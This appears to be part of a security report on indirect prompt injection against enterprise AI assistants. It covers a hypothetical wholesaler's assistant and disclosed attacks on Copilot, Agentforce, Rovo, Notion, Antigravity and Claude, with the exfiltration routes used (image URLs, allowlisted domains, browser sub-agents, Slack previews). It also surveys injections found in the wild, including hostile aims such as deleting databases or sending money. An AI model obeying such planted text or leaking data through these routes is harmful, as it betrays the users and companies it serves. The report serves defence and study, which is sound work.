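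The count also depends on what qualifies as a stage. In nine of the 17 cases of persistence, the hostile text stayed in something like a mailbox or a calendar until it was retrieved. An email stays in a mailbox anyway, so the attacker did nothing extra to reach that stage. If these nine didn't count as persistence, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17. Similarly, ten of the 33 cases of privilege escalation appear as "instruction override", which is hard to distinguish from the prompt injection that came before it.

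Brodt and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign that attacks are evolving. The share of attacks with at least four stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the latest period, but they selected the cases themselves, and there were only 12 in the first period and 21 in the second. Many were demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to publish elaborate attacks. Applications also gained memory and tools over these years, so the list is better evidence of what applications now make possible than of what attackers usually do.

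### Is promptware malware?

Brodt and colleagues compare promptware to conventional malware such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and NotPetya, which spread through company networks in 2017. *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review of the first version of their paper by the security vendor Kodem, accepts that injection is only the way in but finds the malware label imprecise. Promptware contains no executable program, often persists by chance, and spreads through the way people and applications work together.

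Morris II copied itself and stole data, as malware does, but it spread only when someone asked an assistant to draft an email. Brodt and colleagues describe its spread as sublinear, which is much slower than NotPetya's.

Kodem also objects to treating jailbreaking as privilege escalation, because the tools' permissions and the checks around them are what limit privilege. This is a strong point for enterprise applications, where an attacker may not need the model to do anything it would refuse. A company that took the seven stages too literally might spend its budget on a model that resists jailbreaks and leave the service account's permissions unchanged. Kodem adds that two analysts might assign the same incident to different stages, and the difficulty of counting persistence supports this.

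Both sides give much the same practical advice. Brodt and colleagues tell defenders to assume that hostile text will get in and to break the chain later. Kodem recommends the same assumption and emphasizes containment. The malware comparison helps show that an attack can continue after the first email, but it is misleading if it suggests that the attack can do so without the target company's permissions and habits. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a sensible middle course and treats the chain as an optional way to view an attack, with no fixed sequence.

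### Removing one capability at a time

The wholesaler can check what each capability contributes by imagining the assistant without it. An outsider can cause some of the remaining harms in the table, while others can happen without an outsider.

| Capability removed | What this prevents | Harms that remain | What Dana loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted content | Outsiders can't feed the assistant instructions or false facts | Mistakes, hostile colleagues, a poisoned model or tool | Brandt's new shipping date |
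| Access to private data and real orders | Outsiders can't steal prices or alter orders through the assistant | False messages from the support team's address, loss of service | Almost all help with orders |
| Outward communication | Stolen data can't reach an outsider | Altered orders, false notes, bad advice, prices shown to the wrong employee, loss of service | The message to the hotel |
| Changing orders | The assistant can't redirect or cancel goods | Stolen prices, false messages, false notes, bad advice, loss of service | The automatic correction |
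| Memory | An email can't plant a note for a later session | Every harm that can happen in the session that reads the email | Reminders such as Brandt's August closure |

Each removal has to be complete to have the effect in the table. If the developers disconnect the supplier mailbox, untrusted content can still arrive through the delivery-instructions box, the wiki and old notes. To remove outward communication, they have to close outgoing mail and every other channel, including the delivery-instructions box and any links or outside images in replies.

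Read-only access to the database would close that last channel and protect the orders. Willison makes the same point about the MCP server for Supabase, a database service, where the attacker got data out through a reply that the agent wrote into the database.

Partial removal can be weaker than it looks. If the wholesaler allowed messages only to addresses on file, the assistant couldn't write to a stranger, but it could still write to an attacker whose address is on file because they are a customer of the web shop. Allowing a message only to the customer whose order Dana named would be safer.

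Removing any one capability leaves the assistant either unsafe or unable to handle Dana's request. A workable compromise would be to let it read the email and the order, but require Dana's approval before it makes the change or sends the message. This is the supervised case under the Rule of Two. It would protect the hotel's prices as long as Dana checks what she approves, but Meta warns that people may confirm such requests blindly. Even if she checks, she could still approve a false shipping date, because Brandt's email is the only source for it.

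### Why separate tests miss the combined risk

Different people usually look after the parts of such a service. At the wholesaler, one team filters the mail, another manages database accounts, and support staff maintain the wiki. The mail team sees a polite message with no attachment, while the database team sees a permitted change from a valid account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions are authorised. Neither team is responsible for checking whether the email should have been able to cause the change.

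Security reviews can have the same gap. Palo Alto Networks studied downloadable agent skills and found that most mismatches between what a skill declared and what it did came from sloppy documentation. A smaller group of skills combined capabilities that each looked harmless but together stole credentials or data, or ran an attacker's code. A reviewer who approves capabilities one by one could pass every part of such a skill.

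Many tests also cover only part of an attack. *TwinGuard-Lite* (2026) describes a gateway that controls what may enter an AI system's record of a patient. Its test starts with a poisoned item already waiting for admission, so it doesn't model how the item got into the search index or came up in a search. The test also assumes that the patient each item came from is known for certain. These limits are stated in the paper, and a narrow test is a reasonable way to study one control. A hospital would need another test to learn how often hostile text reaches the gateway and whether that assumption holds.

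A check on changes misses different attacks. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a check that compares the changes a person approved with the changes that took place. It records each action's type and target but not its content. At the wholesaler, such a check would confirm that Dana had approved an edit to the Hotel Miramar's order but miss a false address in that edit. It would also miss the theft of the hotel's prices, because reading them changes nothing.

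Checks can also miss attacks because of when they run. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* notes that a check when text arrives misses the text's later effects, while a check when the text takes effect misses the text while it is stored. *ChainWatch* (2026) addresses part of this problem by monitoring the whole sequence of tool calls in a session instead of judging each call alone. But if the assistant saves a note on Monday and uses it on Thursday in another session, possibly with a different employee, monitoring each session separately misses the connection between the two.

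Research on defences is also uneven. Brodt and colleagues found plenty of work on the first two stages of their chain, but only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

The wholesaler's testers can check the whole path by emailing a harmless invented fact to the supplier mailbox, such as a new colour for Brandt's delivery vans, and having Dana ask for a summary of the day's mail. A week later, they would look for the colour in the notes, the order database, and the answers and emails the assistant produces for her colleagues. If it turns up in a message to a hotel, text from a stranger has gone through every part of the service, even if each team's own tests passed.

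## What have researchers demonstrated in real products?

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly used outside content to get private data out of assistants that companies already use. They disclosed flaws in products from Microsoft, Salesforce, Notion, Google and Atlassian. The attacks were demonstrations, and none of the reports names a customer who lost data.

Many of these researchers work for companies that sell security products. Noma Security, which found one of the Salesforce flaws, had recently raised $100 million for its AI agent security platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Such companies have good reason to look for flaws, but also to give them alarming names, so a fix from the affected product's vendor is useful confirmation that a flaw was real.

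### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's work email, chats and files. In January 2025, the research team Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending one email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May and that Aim Labs published it on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

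The attacker needed no account at the victim's company. Once the email was in Copilot's context, its text could make Copilot leak anything else in that context. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past several safeguards in a row, including a classifier meant to catch injected text and a filter meant to remove links from Copilot's answers.

Accounts differ slightly on how EchoLeak gets data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes private data in the address of a link, which someone has to click. Zenity, a security company, lists EchoLeak among the successors of an attack that used an image, which loads without a click. The researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that attack against a Bing agent in June 2023.

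Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first *zero-click* AI vulnerability, meaning the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything. Zenity dates the first demonstration to 2024, when its own technology chief, Michael Bargury, presented what it calls a "0click compromise" of Copilot. Both attacks still require the victim to use Copilot. For someone in Dana's job, an ordinary question about a supplier could trigger the attack.

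Customers didn't have to install anything to get the fix. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft says attackers did not access sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

Researchers found more flaws of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports one in June that could have allowed data theft after a single click. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more, which again needed only an email and no click. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the team behind EchoLeak according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

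The three ReLeak attacks entered the same way but sent data out by different routes. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the routes as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation said the *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running code, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

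Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, before Cato published. Cato knows of no real attacks, but the full headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) misleadingly describes ReLeak, a research finding, as a campaign that looks to steal data from victims.

### Salesforce Agentforce

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of their customers and sales, and its Agentforce product lets them build AI agents that work with those records. Salesforce also offers a public web form called Web-to-Lead, which saves a stranger's answers as a *lead*, a record of a possible customer. The form lets outsiders write in an internal database, as the wholesaler's delivery-instructions box does.

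Noma Security used a Salesforce lead form for an attack it called ForcedLeak. It put hostile text in the form's description field, which can hold about 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), which rates the flaw's severity at 9.4. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent treated the description as instructions, collected other leads' email addresses and put them in an image's URL.

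Salesforce allowed images to load only from a list of sites, so the browser should have blocked this image. Willison explains in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the list still contained a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain and received the leads' data on their own server.

Salesforce corrected the list and added a control called Trusted URLs, meant to keep agents from sending data to unapproved addresses. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that the patches were in place by 8 September 2025 and addressed the immediate risk of data leaks. Agents could still mistake a lead's description for instructions.

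In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that could again be exploited through public forms. Both vendors patched them. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) labels the flaws "exploited in practice", but its AI-generated summary describes only their discovery by researchers, so this is poor evidence of a real attack.

Zenity used the Web-to-Lead form again in SalesBleed, an attack it published on 24 September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that the Trusted URLs check misread some kinds of address, so an image could again carry data to an outside server. This time the agent could also read the Accounts table, which held customers' names and deal sizes. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes Zenity as saying that an attacker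 could have requested any data the agent's query tool could access.

Agentforce sometimes told the employee that it had blocked the content when the data had already left. Antipov mentions a similar problem in another product, Kiro, where data could leave before the user approved the request. A warning or an approval button protects data only if the software holds back the request before any data leaves.

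SalesBleed could also leak data through Slack, the workplace chat service. Slack automatically fetches linked pages to show a preview, and the request could carry the data out without anyone clicking. Agentforce could reply in Slack discussions without asking the employee first or showing who had started the message. An outsider could have used this to send the employee's colleagues a fraudulent link from the company's own agent. Restrictions on images and links to outside servers wouldn't prevent that, because the message stays inside the company.

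Salesforce learned of the problems on 1 June. Zenity confirmed on 19 August that Trusted URLs had been repaired, on 20 August that a label now showed who started a Slack message, and by 21 September that the last fixes were in place. Poireault dates the first repair to 18 August and treats it as the complete fix, but the Slack problem took another month. Agentforce now asks the user to confirm such Slack actions by default. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no public reports of real-world exploitation, and also notes that Trusted URLs is one layer of defence and does not itself prevent prompt injection.

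### Notion and Copilot Cowork

Notion, which makes software for shared documents and databases, released version 3.0 with AI agents in September 2025. A day later, Willison described an attack on it that Abi Raghuram had demonstrated. A user asked the agent to summarise a PDF that contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them, read a private list of clients and their yearly revenue, and sent the list out through its search tool.

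The search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the agent could send the client data to the attacker's server by including it in an address. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses. That would block this route, but Notion 3.0 also connected to services such as Gmail and GitHub, and each connection might provide another. Notion left users to choose which services to connect, and Willison thinks they are unlikely to understand the risk.

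Willison's May 2026 post on Microsoft Copilot Cowork describes a less obvious way to leak data. The agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened a message, its images loaded from outside servers, and the image requests could carry data out, even though the email itself went only to the user.

OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, can create download links that work without a login. An attacker who received such a link could download the whole file. At the wholesaler, a rule that the assistant may write only to Dana would not be enough if her mail program loaded outside images.

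Willison's posts give no vendor response or fix for either flaw, so neither counts as closed on this evidence.

### Two flaws in Atlassian Rovo

In August 2026, two security companies disclosed separate attacks on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant. Rovo searches Jira, where companies track work, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents, along with connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365.

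Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack in which a link to Rovo could contain a ready-written request, which Rovo ran as soon as a logged-in user clicked. The researcher loacker had already reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a service where companies pay researchers for reports. That report, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, includes a video in which Rovo sends a private API key, a kind of password for software, from a Confluence page to an outside server. The same method worked on data from Jira, SharePoint and Outlook.

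Rovo treated the attacker's text as the user's own request. The application mislabeled the text before it reached the model, so even a model that always prioritized the user over documents and emails would have followed it.

In the other attack, described in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo reads tickets and Confluence documents for the task and also sends them to the attacker's website, using a tool that opens web addresses.

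Administrators can switch off web search for their whole organisation, but PromptArmor found that this didn't stop the attack. The setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens search results. An administrator who turned off web search to prevent data theft would probably have assumed that Rovo could no longer contact outside websites.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) objects that the user still has to upload the file and make a request, and that PromptArmor has shown only that Rovo sends the data without asking for approval. It also notes that nobody has independently reproduced the web-search finding.

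Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on its own servers on 8 July. On 5 August, PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable to the file attack, and neither report establishes whether the July fix affected that attack. On 8 August, The Hacker News found no sign of a later fix. Both attacks can reach only data the signed-in user has permission to read.

### A hand-off between agents

The clearest case of one agent passing an attack on to another involves Antigravity, Google's programming tool. In November 2025, PromptArmor showed that a web page posing as a technical guide could mislead the tool's main agent, which ran on Google's Gemini model. According to Willison, the agent collected code and cloud passwords from the user's computer. It then had a second agent, which controlled a web browser, deliver them by visiting the attacker's site.

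Antigravity had a restriction at each stage, but neither stopped the attack. The first kept its file-reading tools from opening the file with the passwords, but it didn't cover the tool for running commands, so the model used that to read the file. The second limited the browser agent to approved sites, but the default list included a public service where anyone can record incoming requests.

The browser agent served much the same purpose as the web tools in the other cases. The attacker didn't have to manipulate it separately, because it received an ordinary request to open a page. Rovo has a similar helper, ResearchAgent, which can navigate websites over many steps. Varonis notes that users have fewer chances to notice the attack when ResearchAgent does the work, because its steps look like normal research.

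In both products, a check at the hand-off could have blocked any address that didn't come from the user. The second agent couldn't easily determine where an address came from if it had only the first agent's request.

### The cases compared

| Case | Where outside content entered | Private data within reach | Way out | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email | Anything in Copilot's context | Link or image in the answer | Fixed it on the server |
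| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Public web form | Sales leads | Image from an expired but approved domain | Corrected the list, added Trusted URLs |
| Notion 3.0, September 2025 | Uploaded PDF | Client list and revenue | Search tool | No fix in Willison's account |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Web page | Code and cloud passwords | Browser agent | Listed this type of flaw as a known issue |
| Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Any successful injection | OneDrive files | Images in an email to the user | No fix in Willison's account |
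| RovoBlast, August 2026 | Link the user clicks | Atlassian and connected services | Image request or ResearchAgent | Stopped such links from running requests |
| Rovo file attack, August 2026 | Uploaded document | Atlassian and connected services | Tool that opens web addresses | Nothing confirmed by 8 August |
| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Public web form | Leads and customer accounts | Images and Slack previews | Repaired Trusted URLs, added confirmation in Slack |
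| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Work emails, chats and files | Image, file link or code | Closed all three routes |

In nearly all of these cases, the data left in a request for a web address. Such requests are useful to attackers because ordinary software makes them constantly, to show a logo or preview a page. The version that uses image requests was more than two years old by the time of SalesBleed, and Zenity cites its history to argue that attackers' methods carry over from one product to the next.

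The cases differ in what the victim had to do. For EchoLeak, ReLeak and the two Salesforce attacks, an employee only had to use the assistant normally. The Notion and Rovo file attacks needed someone to supply the hostile document, and RovoBlast needed a click. Training staff not to click strange links could have helped against RovoBlast, but not against an attack through an email that nobody opened.

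Attackers could have stolen whole files through Copilot Cowork, while researchers extracted a short list in the Notion demonstration. SalesBleed was the only one of the nine demonstrations in which researchers also showed the agent writing to the victim's colleagues.

The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. Microsoft, which can search its own records, has said that attackers didn't obtain sensitive data through EchoLeak. For Rovo, The Hacker News warns that the lack of reported attacks reflects only what the two disclosures contain. A user might not notice such a theft either. PromptArmor reports that someone who reopened the Rovo chat saw suggested changes to the tickets but no trace of the data leaving.

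### Why similar flaws came back

Two of the products had several flaws of the same kind within about 18 months: ForcedLeak, Capsule's finding and SalesBleed in Agentforce, and EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Slack, which Salesforce owns, had a similar flaw earlier. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) records that PromptArmor used prompt injection to reach private channels, and that Slack patched the flaw.

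After ForcedLeak, Salesforce restricted where an agent could send data, but a stranger could still write to the Leads table and the agent could still treat that text as instructions. When Zenity found a gap in the restriction a year later, the rest of the attack worked much as before.

Varonis divides such attacks into three steps, which it calls enter, evade and escape, and warns that if one exit is blocked, attackers can look for another. It uses SearchLeak to argue that the lethal trifecta needs adjusting, because Copilot itself couldn't reach the internet and the data left through trusted services and the browser. But Willison's third condition is the ability to communicate externally, and a browser that loads images for the assistant provides it.

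Lists of approved destinations failed in three ways. Salesforce's list included a domain the company no longer controlled. Antigravity's list included a service open to everyone. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers. In January 2026, Willison described PromptArmor's demonstration that an attacker with an Anthropic account could receive a victim's files through those servers.

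Much less data leaked under a stricter rule in Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat. Claude can open a web address only if the user typed it or a search returned it, so it can't make up an address that contains private data. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had found an exception that also let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul used it to extract the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

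That was a real privacy breach, but Rovo could leak more because it would open any address the agent had composed and could send out entire documents. The difference supports Willison's advice to first restrict the ways data can leave. It also suggests that vendors should restrict both who can compose an address and where it leads.

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The record only partly supports this. A hostile email could still enter Copilot's context and influence it more than a year after EchoLeak. But ReLeak used three different routes to get data out, and researchers tend to return to products where they or their rivals have already found something, so more discoveries don't necessarily mean that Copilot became less safe.

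### Which attacks left something behind

Most of these cases combined prompt injection with tool misuse and involved little or no data poisoning. The two Salesforce attacks come closest to using all three. A malicious lead stays in the Leads table, and Antipov points out that each new question about it gives the attack another chance to work. Blocking one route for stealing data doesn't delete the lead, so a company that received one before the ForcedLeak fix could still have had it when Zenity found the next route.

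The emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak also stayed in a store, the mailbox, until Copilot retrieved them. This is the retrieval-dependent persistence that Brodt and colleagues describe.

RovoBlast needed no stored text because the hostile request was in the link and ran in one session. The Notion and Rovo file demonstrations also ran in one session, using a document the user supplied for the task. PromptArmor notes that hostile text could instead reach Rovo through a support ticket. A ticket stays in Jira, so that attack would be more like the Salesforce cases.

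None of the demonstrations planted a false fact, corrupted a model or left a note in an assistant's memory, so the public evidence for injection and tool misuse in enterprise products is much stronger than the evidence for all three threats combined. The best evidence on memory is still Pulipaka and colleagues' test on the ChatGPT and Claude websites, which involved false notes but no theft from a company.

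The imbalance may partly exist because some attacks are easier to demonstrate than others. A server log containing a customer's deal sizes is convincing within minutes. A false delivery address in a note might take weeks to cause harm, and the vendor could say the assistant simply made a mistake.

### How vendors responded

The table gives the dates for five of the flaws and the number of days from the report to the fix, or to publication for the flaw that was still open.

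| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | By 8 September 2025 | 42 days at most |
| RovoBlast | 4 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 246 days |
| Rovo file attack | 23 May 2026 | Still open on 5 August 2026 | More than 74 days |
| SalesBleed | 1 June 2026 | 19 August to 21 September 2026 | 79 to 112 days |

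Atlassian accepted the RovoBlast report on 6 January and paid $6,000 for it, then took another six months to deploy the fix. When PromptArmor reported a flaw, Atlassian sent thanks and a case number within two days. PromptArmor wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published its findings. By publishing, it warned Atlassian's customers but also revealed to attackers a flaw that Atlassian hadn't confirmed fixing.

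Google, by contrast, listed data theft and running code through prompt injection in Antigravity as "known issues" on its page for researchers. It said it was working to fix them, so reports of them earned no reward. Another researcher reported a leak through images and says Google marked it as intended behaviour. Listing known issues publicly is more honest than silence, but users have to protect themselves until the fix arrives. Willison advises giving coding agents passwords only for test accounts with strict spending limits.

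Anthropic fixed the flaw that Paul found in Claude but paid nothing, saying it had already identified the problem internally. Outsiders can't easily check this, but it raises the possibility that vendors know of more open flaws than they publish.

Vendors usually fix these flaws on their own servers, so customers don't have to install a patch but may not learn that there was a flaw. EchoLeak has a CVE number, but SalesBleed doesn't, and The Hacker News found none for either Rovo flaw. A security team that relies on CVE alerts would have missed SalesBleed and both Rovo flaws, and would not have known to check whether data had leaked before the fix.

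Customers have a few controls, but they need to check what each one covers. Atlassian turns Rovo on by default for its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, and Varonis warns that organisations can't fully uninstall it. According to The Hacker News, administrators can block Rovo for individual apps and, on some Enterprise plans, for groups of users. If a site runs several apps from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat stay available until administrators block Rovo in all of them.

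## Are attackers doing this outside research?

Researchers have shown that outsiders can steal data through commercial assistants. It is harder to establish how often attackers outside research try to do so. The public evidence is of four kinds: published hostile text, criminals' interest in tools, attempts against working systems, and confirmed losses. Published hostile text is plentiful, but very few losses have been publicly confirmed.

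### Hostile text on the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. The researchers first looked for phrases common in known injections. They then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each text belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were harmless, because security blogs and research papers quote injections to explain them.

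Some of the other texts were pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, while others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its rivals. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of the texts were meant to obtain private data, and some were meant to make an agent delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work, and saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

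Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, so part of the rise may come from a larger snapshot if Google counted pages rather than their share of the total.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes twelve cases from live websites. It rates each by the harm it would do if it worked.

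| Severity | Cases | What the text wanted an AI system to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Delete a database; delete files and crash the computer; reveal a company's contact data |
| High | 5 | Promote a fake betting site; buy a subscription; make a donation; buy running shoes; send $5,000 |
| Medium | 2 | Rate a job applicant highly; write only praise for a spa |
| Low | 2 | Produce nonsense; repeat one word millions of times |

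Eight of the twelve are rated high or critical, but the ratings don't reflect how likely an attack is to succeed. A single hidden line that tells any agent reading it to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Destroying data came next at 14.2%, then getting past automated content review at 9.5%.

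One page stands out because its owner clearly stood to gain. It advertised military glasses with a fake discount and fake comments, and contained 24 injections meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 presents this as the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad checker.

The security company Forcepoint published ten more examples in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Forcepoint's researcher, Sewani, lists attempts to steal an API key, trigger payments and delete what may be backups, but names no victim. Another text asked for a poem about corn, and one was under a code comment that labelled it as AI humour. Sewani thinks the label was a disguise, but it may have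 been accurate.

Sewani also argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tooling, but site owners could equally have copied a well-known phrase from one another or from a security blog. The lists from Forcepoint and Unit 42 both include the same website's request for $5,000, so adding their counts would overstate the total.

### Criminal tools and malware

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't establish that anyone has used the tools successfully.

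There is firmer evidence of an attempt by a group already attacking people. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reported in September that the group had put a prompt injection in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The mention of nuclear weapons was presumably meant to make a model refuse to examine the script. The group used the injection to protect ordinary malware from defenders, not to steal data through an assistant. A company whose security team uses an LLM to sort suspicious files could still lose that service when it needs it.

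### Hidden text in résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often job applicants attempt prompt injection against working systems. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, they searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can read but a person can't see. Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

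In more than 90% of the résumés with hidden text, applicants had hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions. Some applicants were already doing this in 2019, before LLM screening was common, to influence keyword searches. The reported percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or 0.07% of the total, contained hidden instructions. The other hidden text is closer to data poisoning.

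Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't clearly support this. In a subset of 62,029 résumés, the detector flagged 793, of which about 683 were genuine, judging by a manual review. A second detector found 41 genuine cases that the first missed. This brings the total to about 724 genuine cases, fewer than the 793 flagged. The true number could still be higher, because the researchers checked only 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged. They found no hidden text in those, but that sample is too small to rule out hundreds of missed cases.

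The paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but its longer dataset shows a temporary peak. The rate was 0.6% to 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the trick. In the other dataset, which covers 17 months, the estimated number of such résumés still grew because more people applied.

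Nobody knows whether the hidden text helped these applicants, because the data didn't include hiring decisions. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method in controlled experiments, using self-promotional text that added no qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were about equally good and few of them used it. When candidates differed more in quality, it worked less well on average but occasionally moved a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one.

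### Planted recommendations

Ordinary businesses have also tried to poison assistants' memory. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 prompts meant to do this in links it saw in 60 days of email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

The links were typically behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. A click opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. As with RovoBlast, the assistant received an outsider's text as if the user had typed it.

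All 31 were real companies, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a website plugin. Their makers advertise them as a way to get a company cited in AI answers. Marketers therefore had finished tools for this kind of injection six months before the report that criminals were developing theirs.

Microsoft counted links, so its figures don't measure how many assistants saved a note or how many people bought something because of a saved note. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported behaviours in Copilot no longer occurred.

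The links are still the best public evidence that outsiders are trying to poison memory in practice. The wholesaler's suppliers would have an obvious motive to do the same, and one click by Dana could be enough to poison the whole support team's notes.

### The Alibaba Cloud case

In December 2026, a prompt injection came from a service that users had deliberately connected. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which people and agents use to manage cloud services, returned error messages addressed to AI agents. A developer noticed them after about an hour of normal use.

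The message asked the agent for the computer's login name and public IP address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The developer's queries required none of this. To find out where the message came from, the developer repeated the request with a separate program and confirmed that the server had a valid Alibaba Cloud certificate. The message appeared only when the request carried the official tool's exact identifier. One other forum user couldn't reproduce it.

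Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It described them as a countermeasure to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and said it would no longer send them as prompts. It attributed the incident to a high rate of requests, but the developer could get the message with a single request. The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had returned the data, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any.

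Choi and colleagues assume that the tools and the services behind them are benign, so their threat model doesn't cover this case. A provenance label would have correctly identified the message as Alibaba Cloud's, but a rule that trusts approved suppliers would still have let it through. A company therefore also has to decide what each approved supplier may ask the agent to do.

### Confirmed losses

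Neither these reports nor those on the product demonstrations name a company that lost money or data through prompt injection. The malicious postmark-mcp package comes closest to a confirmed theft, but it did not use prompt injection.

Most of these studies couldn't have detected a loss. Google and Forcepoint examined web pages, which hold no record of what happened to the agents that read them. Microsoft saw the links but not the purchases. OWASP checked its ranking against real incidents, but the ranking doesn't quantify the damage. The lack of a named victim is therefore only weak evidence that there are no victims.

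### Why is the public record so small?

One explanation is that few serious attacks have happened. Google points out that attackers weigh costs against benefits. Indirect prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably.

Criminals also have easier methods. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) describes a phishing operation that uses AI brands only as bait to collect people's passwords and one-time login codes. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials. Someone with a stolen login to the wholesaler's order database can read the Hotel Miramar's prices without misleading the assistant.

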